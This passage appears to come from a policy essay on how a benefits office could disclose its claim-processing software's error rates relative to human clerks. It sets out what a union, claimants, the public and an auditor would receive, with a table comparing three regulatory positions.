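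The union should see the baseline before the clerks leave, while they can still point out that the sample came from a crisis month or left out the hardest claims. It would receive the sampling method, the definition of an error, the hours worked by staff and contractors, and results pooled by team where the teams are large enough. The office could let it publish a short comment beside the figures. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger than when it was themselves, and suggested that aversion to algorithms may be stronger among people whom an algorithm threatens to replace. Although that comparison was between separate experiments, it is a reason to let the union comment on the figures without giving it the final say over them.

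The auditor would receive everything else, including the individual decisions, the clerks' results listed by code number instead of name, the software's version history, the supplier's tests and any breakdown that might help fraudsters. The auditor would re-decide a sample of claims and state publicly whether the page is accurate and its labels fair. Smaller offices could share an auditor to cut costs.

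Supporters of the three positions would accept different parts of this arrangement.

| Tier | General duty to publish | Policing voluntary claims | Fixed standards and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public page | Yes, in full | Only if the office advertises its software as equal to or better than staff | The software's error rate beside a legal limit, without the clerks' rate |
| Decision letter | Yes, as an addition to the public page | Notice and reasons where the law already requires them, but no compulsory error rate | Yes, since it gives the claimant reasons and a review |
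| Union | Yes | Only if the employer and union agree on it | Yes for effects on working conditions, less clearly for the comparison |
| Auditor | Yes, to verify the public page | Yes when a claim looks suspicious, but not as a routine | Yes, to check that the office meets the limit |

All three groups could accept an auditor with access to the files, though they disagree about when the auditor should come. They disagree most about the public page. A legislature could ease the worry about complacency by printing the legal limit next to both rates, but people who want to police only voluntary claims would still object unless the page were voluntary.
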